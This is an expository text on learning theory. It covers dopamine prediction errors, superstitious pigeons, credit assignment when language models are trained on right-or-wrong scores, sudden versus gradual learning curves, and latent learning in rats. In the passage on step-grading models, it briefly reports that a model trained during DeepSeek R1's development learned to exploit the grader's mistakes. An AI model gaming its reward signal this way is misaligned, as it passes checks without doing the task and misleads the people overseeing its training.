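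The best value of λ depends on how noisy the rewards are. With λ = 1, the agent learns from the actual return, which is correct on average but can have high *variance* because it includes every random event between the action and the end of the episode. If each step of the chain also added or subtracted 1 at random, the return from the first situation would have a standard deviation of 2, and in an episode of 1,000 steps it would be about 32. With λ = 0, the agent learns from the randomness of only one step, but it relies on its own estimate of the next situation's value, which may be wrong. In the first episode, that estimate is 0 when the true value is 1. This error is called *bias*, and it shrinks as the estimates improve. Intermediate values of λ give some variance and some bias.

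### Dopamine as a prediction error

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that the brain computes the temporal-difference error. Schultz had recorded dopamine neurons, midbrain cells that release the chemical dopamine, while monkeys received fruit juice. The neurons fired in a burst when juice came unexpectedly. Once a signal had regularly preceded the juice, they fired at the signal rather than at the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped at the time the juice was due.

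The formula gives the same pattern. If the juice is worth 1, unexpected juice produces an error of 1 − 0 = 1. After training, the signal raises the monkey's expectation from 0 to 1, so the error of 1 occurs at the signal. When the expected juice arrives, the error is 1 − 1 = 0, and if it doesn't arrive, the error is 0 − 1 = −1.

Later experiments tested whether dopamine also causes learning. In one, researchers blocked rats from learning the link between two neutral cues, then restored the learning by artificially activating dopamine neurons. Neither cue had ever been paired with a reward, so the dopamine signal cannot represent only amounts of reward. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) reviews other evidence that dopamine does more than transfer value from a reward to a cue.

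The most direct challenge is that dopamine may reflect a search backwards from the reward, much as Kamin had imagined. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that an animal that receives a reward checks whether a cue came before it more often than chance would explain. This can give a very different answer from looking forward from the cue. If a cue comes before every reward but only one cue in ten leads to a reward, the probability of a reward after the cue is 10%, while the probability that the cue came before a reward is 100%. In simulations, their model reproduced blocking, unblocking and the dopamine responses to rewards of different sizes and probabilities, so those older findings fit both accounts.

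They therefore measured dopamine release in mice in cases where the predictions differ. In the first test, mice that had never tasted sucrose in a laboratory received drops of it at random times, on average every 12 seconds. If dopamine signals a prediction error, the response should be largest for the first drops and shrink a little as the mice come to expect sucrose in that place, but it grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so the response did not grow simply because they were learning to like sucrose.

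In another test, a tone came three seconds before the sucrose. The dopamine response to the tone appeared long before the mice began to lick in anticipation, and had already peaked when the licking began. On the standard account, the dopamine response and the licking should develop together, because the error trains the value that drives the licking. When the experimenters later stopped giving sucrose, the mice stopped licking in response to the tone, but their dopamine response to it persisted.

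In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) replied with an experiment in which the backward search makes the wrong prediction. They taught mice that an odour, A, led to water 75% of the time. One group then also received water without an odour, on trials that had previously had neither. Another group received the same extra water, but always after a new odour, C. In both groups, A now came before half of the rewards, so an animal that looked back from the water would have equal reason to lose interest in A. Only the mice that received the extra water without an odour licked less to A, and their dopamine response to A also fell much further than the other group's.

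Temporal-difference learning can explain this by the reward the mice expect while they wait. If unannounced water raises the value of waiting from 0 to 0.3, an odour worth 0.75 produces a prediction error of 0.45 instead of 0.75. When C signals the extra water, the credit is assigned to C and the value of waiting stays low.

But this explanation depends on how the model divides the wait into situations. A version with no situations for the wait predicted no change in the response to A, while a version that kept perfect time throughout predicted a drop in both groups. The formula makes no prediction here until someone chooses a division, which gives its defenders a good deal of freedom. Qian and colleagues reduced that freedom by using temporal-difference errors to train recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one moment to the next. The networks developed a description of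 the task similar to the best version the researchers had built by hand. A 2025 commentary in *Nature Neuroscience*, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes*, described the results as reaffirming the prediction-error account.

Newer experiments have raised a different problem with the learning rate. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave thirsty mice a short tone followed by sucrose and varied only the gap between trials. The last column is the product of the other two.

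| Gap between trials | Average trials before mice licked at the tone | Approximate training time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |

Removing nine out of ten rewards did not change how long the mice took to learn. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same pattern, appearing after 36 trials with 60-second gaps and after 3.6 trials with 600-second gaps. Temporal-difference models can fit these numbers only if the learning rate is set separately for each gap. They do not predict that the rate should grow in proportion to the gap. The result also shows that the choice of axis can make learning curves misleading. The group with 600-second gaps appears to learn ten times faster when the curves are plotted against trials, even though the curves overlap when plotted against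 time.

An older family of theories also relates learning speed to time, but uses the ratio of the gap between rewards to the length of the cue. Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, argue that behaviour depends on how much information a cue gives about when the reward will come. But Austen and Sanderson (2020), in *Cue duration determines response rate but not rate of acquisition*, trained 32 mice with cues of 10 and 40 seconds, separated by the same two-minute gaps, and found that the mice responded more to the short cue but did not start responding to it any sooner. This result fits a rule based on the gap between rewards better than one based on the ratio of that gap to cue length.

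In a 2026 preprint, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues tested what happens when rewards come without the cue. Mice first learned that two tones, A and B, each led to sucrose half the time. One group then heard only A, without sucrose, until they stopped licking. When sucrose followed A again, they relearned it within a few trials, so they had kept some memory of it. For a second group, the experimenters mixed rewarded B trials among the unrewarded A trials. These mice relearned A as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never did. Suppressing dopamine neurons during B's rewards protected the memory of A.

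Defenders of the prediction-error account often argue that mice store separate memories for separate contexts and merely switch context when the rewards stop. If this is right, mice should have safely stored their memory of A after enough unrewarded trials. To test this, the experimenters ran five sessions of unrewarded A trials and gave the B rewards only in later sessions. The mice still relearned A slowly, which is hard to explain if what happens to a memory depends on the context the animal infers while the cue goes unrewarded.

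Dopamine may also affect performance directly. According to *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, anticipatory licking follows the size of the dopamine response to a cue more closely than it follows the value the mouse has learned. If so, licking is an imperfect measure of value, and some of the disagreement between the models may come from treating licking and value as the same.

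The backward-search model has passed several difficult tests but failed at least one, the experiment with odour C. The prediction-error account can explain that experiment, given the right description of the wait, but it does not readily explain the effect of spacing. Most of the results against the prediction-error account come from one laboratory in San Francisco, so independent replications would be very useful. In both accounts, an animal does more than strengthen whatever came just before the reward.

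### Superstitious pigeons

B. F. Skinner thought he had found a case in which animals credited a reward to behavior that hadn't caused it. In 1948 he put hungry pigeons in a cage where a hopper offered food for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the birds were doing. Six of the eight developed a distinct habit. One turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads like pendulums. Skinner called this superstition. He argued that each bird had happened to be doing something when the food came, and that the food strengthened that behavior, so the bird was more likely to be doing it at the next feeding too.

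The linear rule from the 1950s has a similar effect when two actions always earn the same reward. Chance pushes their probabilities up and down until one action takes over, and a learner that starts with a probability of ½ for each is equally likely to end up with either. A baseline prevents this because once the learner expects the reward every time, receiving it no longer raises either action's probability.

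John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment in 1971 and recorded what their pigeons did second by second. Early in the interval between feedings, different birds turned, flapped or walked along the wall. As feeding time approached, they all did much the same thing, pecking at the wall near the hopper. Accidental reward does not explain why the birds settled on similar behaviour. It also predicts that they would keep putting their heads in the hopper opening, since that is where their heads usually were when food came in the early sessions. Instead, that habit gave way to pecking, which food had rarely followed.

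Pigeons eat by pecking, so a better explanation is that the birds had learned when to expect food, and expecting it prompted feeding behaviour. The turning and flapping filled the time when food was unlikely. Skinner's birds may have assigned credit quite accurately, to the passage of time, and he may have mistaken the side effects for errors. Algorithms that strengthen every action before a reward still risk learning superstitions.

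### One score for thousands of tokens

Reinforcement learning on language models carries that risk when a whole answer, which may be 5,000 tokens long, gets a single right-or-wrong score. The score carries the most information, one bit, when the model solves the problem half the time. If the model solves it 1% of the time, the score carries 0.08 bits on average. In pretraining, the single word "Paris" carries 2.3 bits if the model gave it a probability of 0.2. This comparison exaggerates the difference in useful information, because much of what ordinary text teaches has no bearing on solving problems, but it still shows how little a model can learn from one scored attempt.

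Suppose an answer consists of 1,000 choices between two equally likely tokens, and only one choice decides whether the answer is correct. All the choices share the same advantage, which is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Every answer then pushes the decisive choice in the right direction, because a correct answer strengthens the right token and a wrong answer weakens the wrong one. The other 999 choices are pushed in random directions. After n answers, the decisive choice has moved in proportion to n, but each of the others has typically moved only in proportion to √n.

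Averaging over many answers therefore assigns credit correctly in the end, but slowly. After 100 answers, the decisive choice has moved about ten times as far as a typical irrelevant one. But there are 999 irrelevant choices, and their combined random movement is still about three times as large as the decisive choice's movement. The two become equal after roughly 1,000 answers, which is also the number of tokens in each answer. Real models do better than this because most tokens are nearly certain from the context, so their updates are tiny.

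In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) updated the model only on the 20% of tokens where it was least certain, which are often the points where its reasoning could go a different way. Qwen3-32B's accuracy was 7.7 percentage points higher on the AIME 2024 competition and 11.0 points higher on AIME 2025 than with training on all tokens. The 8-billion-parameter version did about equally well either way. The method still gives all the chosen tokens the same score, so it removes noise but doesn't identify which of the uncertain choices were good.

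Other methods estimate the value of an unfinished answer, as temporal-difference learning does for a situation in the chain. The simplest way is to stop after a step and have the model finish the answer several times. If six of eight continuations from the end of step three are correct, the value at that point is about 0.75. If only two of eight are correct after step four, the value has fallen to 0.25, and step four gets an advantage of −0.5. With so few continuations, the standard error of that difference is about 0.2, so the method can detect only serious mistakes.

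*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad et al., 2025) used this procedure in place of PPO's second network, which the paper found to be poor at distinguishing good next steps from bad ones. The method was more accurate than PPO on two sets of mathematics problems and reached the same accuracy in as little as a third of the time, despite having to generate the extra continuations. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo et al., 2025) reduced the computation by giving credit to stretches of text instead of single steps. The paper reported gains of 6 to 12 percentage points over PPO and GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On harder problems with long answers, the method scored 7 to 11 points higher than GRPO, but answers were limited to 2,000 or 4,000 tokens, so the advantage may be smaller when the model can write longer answers.

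Another approach is to train a separate model to grade each step. This needs no extra continuations, so it may take less computation, but grading each step is worse than giving a single score if the grades are wrong. DeepSeek tried this while developing R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, and gave it up. Its developers found it hard to define a step and hard to judge whether one was correct, and the model being trained learned to exploit the grader's mistakes.

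In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) used detailed feedback that most training discards. When a program fails, the computer usually returns an error message as well as a score of 0. They showed the model this message and had it recalculate the probability of each token in its failed answer. Training then moved the model's original probabilities toward the recalculated ones, so each token got its own training signal. On difficult problems with only right-or-wrong scores, the method needed about a third as many tries as repeated independent attempts to be equally likely to find a solution.

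## The view that individuals learn in sudden steps

The rules for strengthening actions and assigning credit change a learner a little at a time. Several psychologists have argued instead that an individual solves a problem all at once, and that gradual learning curves come from the tasks experimenters choose and how they average their results.

### Köhler's apes

Wolfgang Köhler, a German psychologist, studied chimpanzees on Tenerife during the First World War. He thought Thorndike's boxes gave the cats no chance to show intelligence. A cat in the box could not see how pulling a loop would move a bolt, so it could do little but try things at random. Köhler gave his chimpanzees problems in which they could see everything they needed.

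In one of them, he fixed a banana to the ceiling in the corner of a room and left a wooden box two and a half metres away. An ape named Sultan soon gave up jumping for the banana and paced up and down. Then he stopped in front of the box, tipped it quickly towards the banana, climbed on it and tore the banana down. The episode took about five minutes, but only a few seconds passed between the pause at the box and the first bite. Köhler attached great importance to this pattern of a pause followed by one smooth, complete action, which he called insight. He argued that Sultan had come to see the box as a way of reaching the banana.

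A solution like Sultan's could in principle meet Thorndike's standard for understanding, but Sultan may have learned the parts of the solution earlier in his life. In the 1980s Robert Epstein and his colleagues gave pigeons a version of the problem. They trained the birds separately to push a small box towards a spot on the floor and to climb on a box and peck a toy banana. Then they hung the banana out of reach and put the box somewhere else. The birds hesitated, looked back and forth between the banana and the box, pushed the box under the banana and climbed up. In *Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires*, Epstein (1987) explained the solution as two separately trained sets of behaviour joining up, and the hesitation as competition between them.

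The pigeons show that a sudden solution can follow a long history of ordinary reward. But nobody had rewarded the birds for pushing the box and then climbing on it to reach the banana, so the law of effect does not fully explain the first success either.

### Hypotheses in rats

Dewsbury (2000), in a history of research on animal cognition in the 1930s, repeats Bertrand Russell's joke that American rats rush about frantically until they solve a problem by chance, while German rats find the solution in their inner consciousness. But by the 1930s, some American psychologists doubted that their rats were rushing about at random.

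One of them, Karl Lashley, noticed that rats learning to choose a lit alley over a dark one often spent a period always turning the same way or alternating between left and right. In 1929 he suggested that these habits were attempted solutions, and that practice before the right attempt might contribute nothing to the final learning.

Isadore Krechevsky tested the idea in 1932 by examining each rat's choices in order. If the lit alley is on the left half the time, a rat that always turns left will score 50%, and so will a rat that chooses at random. Their learning curves are both flat, but their sequences of choices differ. Krechevsky found long runs of systematic choices in the flat part of the curve and called them "hypotheses". In *On the Pre-Solution Period in Learning*, he describes the rat as "attempting various solutions and giving them up when they fail".

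Krechevsky (1933) then ran two groups of rats for 14 days on a task that had no solution, in which they could adopt any of eight hypotheses. Rats from a strain bred to do well in mazes tended to adopt rules about position, while those from a strain bred to do badly tended to adopt rules about what they saw.

These experiments established that rats do not behave randomly before they solve a problem, but not that the rats were testing ideas. A learner that changes in small steps can also make the same choice many times in a row. If turning left brings food half the time, each success makes another left turn more likely, and the rat may settle into a habit of turning left. The habit will not last if failures also weaken it, because under a linear rule an action that already has a probability of 0.95 gains very little from a success and loses much more from a failure.

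### How averaging hides a jump

Krechevsky examined individual choices, but most experimenters trained a group and plotted its average. Suppose each learner in the group always fails until it finds the answer and always succeeds afterward. On each trial, a learner that does not yet know the answer has a chance c of finding it.

1. The chance of still not knowing is 1 − c after one trial and (1 − c)ⁿ after n trials.
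2. The share of the group that knows is therefore 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ, and this is also the group's average score.
3. Under the linear rule, each strengthening leaves a fraction 1 − a of the gap to certainty. A learner that starts at zero and whose correct response is strengthened on every trial, for example because a teacher shows it the answer, reaches a probability of 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

If a equals c, the two curves are identical. When both are 0.1, the average success rate is 65% after ten trials and 88% after twenty. But after ten trials, every small-step learner succeeds 65% of the time. Among the jumping learners, 65% always succeed and the rest always fail, so none of them ever performs at the level the group curve shows.

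When individuals learn in sudden jumps, the group average rises as more of them jump, so its curve can have any rising shape, depending on when the jumps occur. In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) simulated 50 learners that each went from near chance to near perfection between one block of trials and the next, at different times. Their average rose steadily over 100 blocks. William Estes had warned in 1956 that an infinite variety of individual curves can produce the same average curve, so the average alone cannot show whether individuals learned gradually or suddenly.

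The curve for Thorndike's cat 12 comes from one animal, so averaging over animals cannot explain its shape. A single jump fits the curve poorly, because the cat's average escape time fell with each set of six trials. Two or three jumps would fit better, and so would one jump followed by gradual improvement in performing the movement.

### Bower's test

The two kinds of learner have the same average curve but make different patterns of errors. In 1961 the American psychologist Gordon Bower used this difference to test the two accounts. He had 29 people learn which digit, 1 or 2, went with each of ten pairs of consonants. They guessed the digit and then saw the correct answer. Someone who doesn't know a pair is right half the time, so the error rate starts at 50% under both accounts. Bower estimated the chance of learning a pair on any one trial at about 0.34.

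If learning is a jump, an error means that the person did not know the pair on that trial. All earlier practice has had no effect, so the chance of another error on the next trial is the same however late this one occurs. If learning is gradual, a late error is just bad luck, and the next answer will probably be correct.

| Trial | Chance of an error, either account | Chance after an error on the previous trial, if learning is a jump | The same, if learning is gradual |
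|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 22% | 33% | 22% |
| 4 | 14% | 33% | 14% |
| 6 | 6% | 33% | 6% |

The test is equivalent to checking whether performance is flat before the last error. A learner who jumps should be right half the time on those trials, with no improvement. Bower's data fitted the jump account much better than gradual learning. The standard deviation of errors per pair was also near 1.45, about what the jump account predicted, whereas gradual learning predicted about 1.0.

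This is strong evidence, but only for very simple material. Matching a pair of letters to one of two digits leaves little room for partial knowledge. For harder tasks, later models in the same tradition often added an intermediate state, so that the learner made two jumps.

Smith and Ell looked for jumps in a harder task, in which people sorted striped patterns into two categories that differed by a simple rule. They used the backward learning curve, a method the psychologist Hayes introduced in the 1950s. It lines up learners at the moment each one reaches a criterion, here at least five correct answers out of six, and averages their results on each trial before and after that moment. People averaged 56% correct before reaching the criterion and 97% after. In a similar task with rectangles, the figures were 55% and 96%.

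Lining up records in this way can create an apparent jump, because it picks out a poor block followed by a good one. Smith and Ell checked for this with 676 simulated learners and found that the alignment had almost no effect on scores as far apart as these. But each simulated learner had one fixed level of ability before the criterion and another after it. The check therefore shows that the method measures the size of a jump accurately, but it does not rule out a rapid climb over several blocks.

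### Sudden rises in conditioned animals

In 2004, Randy Gallistel, Stephen Fairhurst and Peter Balsam applied the argument about averages to animal conditioning. They reanalysed individual records from pigeons pecking at a light that came before food, rabbits and rats blinking at a signal, rats putting their heads into a food hopper, rats in a plus-shaped maze, and mice finding a platform in a pool of water. In every task the group average rose gradually, while individuals often went from untrained to trained performance in almost a single step.

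They located the steps with a change-point method, which works on the running total of an animal's responses. Plotted against trials, this total forms a straight line while the response rate is steady and bends when the rate changes. Suppose a rat makes no responses for 20 trials and then six on each of the next ten, for a total of 60. A straight line from beginning to end would pass through 40 at trial 20, where the actual total is still 0. This is the largest gap between the line and the actual total, so the method marks trial 20 as a possible change point. It then tests whether the rates before and after that trial differ by more than a chosen threshold.

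Gallistel and his colleagues also fitted each record with a Weibull function,

R = A(1 − e^(−(t/L)^s))

where R is the response rate on trial t, A is its final level, L sets how late the rise comes and s how abrupt it is. With s = 1 the curve is the one the linear rule predicts, and a large s makes it almost a step. If L is 50 trials, the rise from 10% to 90% of the final level takes 110 trials when s is 1 but only 14 when s is 10.

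The average rose smoothly because the animals differed widely in when they began to respond. Gallistel and his colleagues therefore recommended measuring the onset for each animal separately. They suggested that an animal collects evidence that the signal predicts food and begins to respond, at close to full strength, once the evidence passes a threshold. On their account, the evidence may build up gradually but the decision to act on it is sudden, whereas on Bower's account nothing builds up before the jump.

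In *Autoshaped Head Poking in the Mouse*, Papachristos and Gallistel (2006) trained mice, which came to poke their heads into an opening in anticipation of food. In most mice, poking increased abruptly, but the jumps tended to come between sessions. If evidence accumulated only during trials, we would not particularly expect it to pass the threshold between sessions. Some of the jumps may reflect sleep, or a change in how hungry or alert the mouse was from one day to the next.

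In a later study of smell, *Distinct Age-Specific Effects on Olfactory Associative Learning in C57BL/6 Substrains*, mice that learned the rule went from about two water rewards a day to more than 30. Because the experimenters divided each record into an early, shallow phase and a later, steep one, some difference between the phases was inevitable, but one this large is still striking.

The learning curves of individual people practising a skill also show breaks. Yoni Donner and Joseph Hardy studied users of an online training site, about 25,000 of whom had completed more than 500 trials on tasks such as matching symbols or thinking of words that begin with three given letters. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection*, the group averages followed smooth curves almost perfectly, but a smooth curve best fitted only 14% to 22% of individuals, depending on the task. Curves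 with one, two or three breaks fitted the rest better.

A break in such a curve is weaker evidence of sudden learning than a jump from guessing to mastery. These people could do the tasks from the beginning, and they improved gradually between breaks. A new strategy could cause a break, but so could a holiday or a new keyboard.

### Gradual learning behind a threshold

Harris (2011), in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, repeated the individual analysis on rats and reached the opposite conclusion. A light or sound came on for 30 seconds and ended with a food pellet, 20 times a day for 18 days. Harris counted how often each rat put its head into the food tray during the signal and subtracted the count from the 30 seconds before.

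The average followed a smooth curve almost perfectly, as it would on either view. Harris then fitted a Weibull function to each of 22 rats. The rats reached 10% of their final rate after 24 trials on average, with a range from 3 to 113. They took another 129 trials on average, or more than six days of training, to reach 90%, with a range from 7 to 357. The rats therefore began to improve at different times, as Gallistel and his colleagues had found, but most then improved slowly.

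Harris also tried a model in which the strength of learning grows by the linear rule, and the rat responds only when the strength exceeds a threshold. Early learning then doesn't show in the rat's responses, so the curve begins with a flat stretch. This model explained 30.0% of the variation in the records, against 30.3% for the Weibull function. Both figures are low because rats vary a lot from trial to trial. When Harris averaged the trials in groups of five, the figures rose to 54.3% and 54.9%, and the two models still fitted equally well.

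A threshold can explain a long delay followed by a slow rise, but it can't easily explain a long delay followed by a fast one. In this model, the time from 10% to 90% of the visible range depends only on the learning rate, not the threshold. A fast rise therefore requires fast learning, which would reach an ordinary threshold early. If a rat did nothing for 100 trials and then completed its rise in 20, the threshold would have to be within about one part in 60,000 of the maximum strength.

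This problem arises for few of Harris's rats. A typical rat went from 10% to 90% between trials 13 and 88, which requires a threshold at about a quarter of the maximum. The rat with the longest delay made the same rise between trials 113 and 222, which requires a threshold at nearly nine-tenths of the maximum, a high but not absurd figure. A policy gradient needs no threshold because it already produces a long plateau followed by a fast rise.

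Harris also found that the change-point method can produce a sudden jump from gradual learning. When he lined up the rats' records at their change points, the average jumped sharply from one trial to the next, as other researchers had reported from the same kind of experiment. He then generated artificial records from the smooth curves he had fitted, added random variation like that of the rats, and analysed them in the same way. The same jump appeared, although the underlying curves had none. The method tends to select places where an unusually low trial happens to come just before an unusually high one, so averaging many records lined up at those places produces a step.

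This removes one kind of evidence for jumps, but it does not affect Bower's test, which uses no change points. It also doesn't explain why Gallistel and his colleagues found much shorter rises in their tasks than Harris found in his. In 2008, Kehoe and colleagues had found that the eyelid responses of individual rabbits grew gradually. Learning may be more abrupt in some tasks than in others, in which case a survey of only one kind of task would give the wrong impression.

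### Sudden switches from small steps

Smith and Ell also argued that models that learn by small steps cannot reproduce the jumps people make when they discover a rule. They tested ALCOVE, a model that compares each new item with remembered examples and gradually adjusts how heavily it weights each feature. None of the 8,960 combinations of settings they tested produced a jump like people's.

In *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2023) built a model that learns in small steps but does switch abruptly, though in a different task. They showed 99 people clouds of moving dots, and each person had to learn from feedback which of two keys to press. For the first 400 trials, only the direction of motion predicted the right key. The dots were also orange or purple, but the colour was random. Then, without any announcement,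 colour began to predict the right key as well. This mattered most on the noisiest trials, where only 5% of the dots moved together and people who relied on motion were right only about 60% of the time.

Afterwards, 57 of the 99 people said they had used the colour. To find sudden switches, Löwe and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's accuracy on the noisiest trials and compared its steepness with that of the curves for 20 people for whom colour never became useful. In 49 of the 99, accuracy rose more steeply than in anyone in the comparison group. These 49 switched on average 130 trials after colour became useful, but the delay varied widely between people.

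The researchers then trained 99 very simple networks on the same task. Each had one input for motion and one for colour, and computed

output = (motion gate × motion weight × motion) + (colour gate × colour weight × colour)

with some random noise. A positive output meant one key and a negative output the other. After each trial the network changed its gates and weights slightly to reduce its error. The learning rule had two further parts, random noise in every update and a penalty that constantly pulled the gates towards zero. The rule stayed the same throughout.

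In 46 of the 99 networks, accuracy rose more steeply than in any of 99 comparison networks. This sudden switch came on average 175 trials after colour became useful. The other 53 networks made no such switch. The networks differed because noise had pushed their colour weights away from zero by different amounts while colour was still random. This had no effect on behaviour at the time because the penalty kept the colour gates near zero, and even a large weight contributes almost nothing when multiplied by such a small number. Löwe and colleagues call the contents of these weights "silent knowledge". When colour became useful, the average colour weight was 1.2 in the networks that later switched and 0.4 in the others.

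The difference matters because the push that opens the gate equals the colour signal, which averaged 0.22, times the weight, times the error. If the error is 0.5, the push is 0.13 for a weight of 1.2 and 0.04 for a weight of 0.4. The penalty pulls the gate shut with a force of 0.07, so the gate opens in the first case. This makes the weight grow faster, which in turn opens the gate faster still. In the second case, the gate stays shut until noise makes the weight larger.

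Löwe and colleagues confirmed part of this explanation by giving new networks the average weights of those that had switched. The proportion of networks that made a sudden switch rose from 46.5% to 70.7%. No network switched suddenly without noise in the updates, and all of them did with enough noise.

The term "silent knowledge" overstates what the networks had. The weights it describes came from noise before colour predicted anything, and they made the networks ready to learn about colour but did not encode the rule. The result also depends on the penalty. With a different standard penalty, or none, all the networks found the colour rule sooner, and the human pattern of long delays and non-switchers disappeared. In larger networks with a layer of 48 units between input and output, only 18 of 99 switched suddenly. The model therefore does not establish that people learn this way, but it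 refutes the general claim that an abrupt change of strategy requires an abrupt learning process.

### Mice in a labyrinth

Some improvements happen too suddenly to fit any of the slow curves above. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) connected a mouse's cage to a dark maze for one night and let the mouse come and go freely. The maze had six levels of branching, with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. For ten thirsty mice, one dead end supplied a drop of water at most once every 90 seconds.

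All ten mice found the water within about 33 minutes and fewer than 17 visits to the maze. The shortest route from the entrance required six correct choices, each among three options, so a mouse choosing at random would get all six right about once in 729 attempts. After roughly ten rewards, the mice made wrong turns about a third as often as at the start. Late in the night, three-quarters of the runs to the water were perfect, and the fastest took two seconds. Mice in standard laboratory tasks often need thousands of trials to learn a single choice between two options.

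The mice were not simply following a scent trail. After several hours, the experimenters rotated the maze by 180 degrees for four of the mice, so that any scent marks would lead to the wrong place. Three still went to the water first, and the fourth went there after one visit to the wrong end.

Rosenberg and colleagues report that many individual mice improved discontinuously from one minute to the next, which they interpret as sudden insight into the structure of the maze. A mouse's rate of collecting water could rise suddenly, and so could the number of long, direct runs it made to the water from distant parts of the maze.

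Counting rewards makes the learning look faster than it was. A mouse in the maze made about 2,000 choices an hour and had explored widely before it first found water. Mice that received no water in the maze spent 44% of the night there, almost as much as the thirsty mice (47%). A mouse could have learned the corridors gradually during these visits, then suddenly begun to use that knowledge once it had a reason to go somewhere in particular. The sudden start of the direct runs therefore doesn't show whether the mouse learned gradually or had a sudden insight.

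### Sudden changes inside a smooth loss curve

A single learner's curve can also be an average, because most tests contain many different problems. If a language model learns to solve 1,000 problems one by one, each in a single jump, its overall score rises by a tenth of a percentage point at a time and the curve looks smooth. The algebra is the same as for averaging a group of animals that each learn in a single jump.

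Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such jumps in models learning to predict text. The usual curve for these models shows the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. They looked at the loss for each token separately. Because predicting one token may require several skills, which the model may learn at different times, they also split each token's loss by the direction in which the weights moved. Their method, POLCA, has three steps.

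1. At regular points in training, find the directions in which the loss curves most sharply as the weights change. Later, discard any direction along which the loss did not fall overall.
2. For every token, estimate how much of the change in its loss came from movement in each direction. If a token's loss falls by 2 for each unit of movement in some direction, and the weights move 0.01 units that way, the direction accounts for a fall of about 0.02. POLCA adds a correction for curvature.
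3. Group together the tokens whose losses changed at similar times along the same direction, on the assumption that they depend on the same skill.

They first tried this on a model with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. The known skills were getting each digit of the answer right and carrying a 1 from one column to the next. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits fairly well but not the carries. In the best group, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% using POLCA. The model had evidently learned something specific to carrying that the ordinary curves did not show.

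They then trained a model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia. Using POLCA, they found groups of tokens that shared a grammatical pattern, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some of these groups improved suddenly along one direction while their ordinary loss curves stayed smooth. In another case, the loss fell for one group of noun phrases as it rose for a similar group. Opposite changes like these partly cancel out in the average.

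Kangaslahti and colleagues conclude that a model goes through many breakthroughs that don't show in the overall curve. In the addition task, 35.5% of the POLCA groups had a hidden breakthrough, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. However, they date a breakthrough to the point where a curve bends most sharply, and count it as hidden if, on average for the group, that point comes after the overall loss has levelled off. Even a gentle curve has a sharpest bend, so the percentage measures how many groups changed late and is little evidence of how suddenly they changed. For each direction, POLCA also left out the tokens whose loss rose along it, nearly half of the tokens in the addition task.

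The evidence that the groups correspond to real skills is stronger than the evidence that the model acquired each skill in a jump. Both models were also very small and learned from text rather than from reward. Applying POLCA to large models would take substantial resources, because it needs many saved copies of the weights from closely spaced points in training.

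## The view that reward governs performance more than learning

Supporters and critics of small-step strengthening disagreed about how quickly animals learn, but most on both sides took a rise in performance as a sign that the animal had just learned something. Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, thought that an animal could learn a great deal before its performance improved. His evidence came from hungry rats that seemed to have learned a maze before they had any reason to hurry through it.

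### Rats that found food late

Hugh Blodgett, also at Berkeley, published the first of these experiments in 1929. He ran hungry rats once a day through a maze of six units, each with a correct turn and a blind alley. One group found food in the box at the end of every run. A second group found the box empty for the first six days and ate in their home cages about two hours after each run. From the seventh day on, they found food in the box. A third group first found food on the third day.

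The rats' errors hardly fell while the box was empty, then dropped sharply the day after they first found food there. For the group that first got food in the maze on day 7, the published curve falls from roughly two errors a run to about one. Within another day or two, these rats did about as well as those that had eaten in the maze from the start. Blodgett called what the rats had learned on the unrewarded runs *latent learning*.

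Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with more rats and a 14-unit maze. One group always found food, another never did, and a third found it only from day 11. All three began at around ten errors a run. By day 11, the curves show about three errors for the group that always found food and about seven for the other two. The third group found its first food at the end of that day's run, and on day 12 it made about three errors. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook summary of the data, the third group matched the always-fed group from then on.

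The linear rule cannot produce both curves with one learning rate. The always-fed rats went from ten errors to three in ten rewarded runs, so each reward removed about 11% of the remaining errors. At that rate, one reward should have brought the third group from seven errors to about six. To bring it down to three, a single reward would have to remove 57% of the errors, and then the always-fed rats would have made about four errors on their second day. An eligibility trace can credit all 14 turns after one run, but it doesn't explain the difference, because it would have done the same for the always-fed rats after their first meal. The difference must come from the ten days the third group had already spent in the maze.

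A fourth group found food for ten days and then found the box empty. Its errors soon rose. A strengthening theorist would say that the connections had weakened, while Tolman would say that the rats still knew the way and no longer had a reason to take it. The curve alone fits either account. (Taking reward away can also improve performance, as it did on probe trials in mice.)

### Maps and motives

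Tolman concluded that reward mainly affects what a rat does with its knowledge. On this view, the unfed rats had been learning where the blind alleys were, but kept entering them because there was no food at the end to make avoiding them worthwhile.

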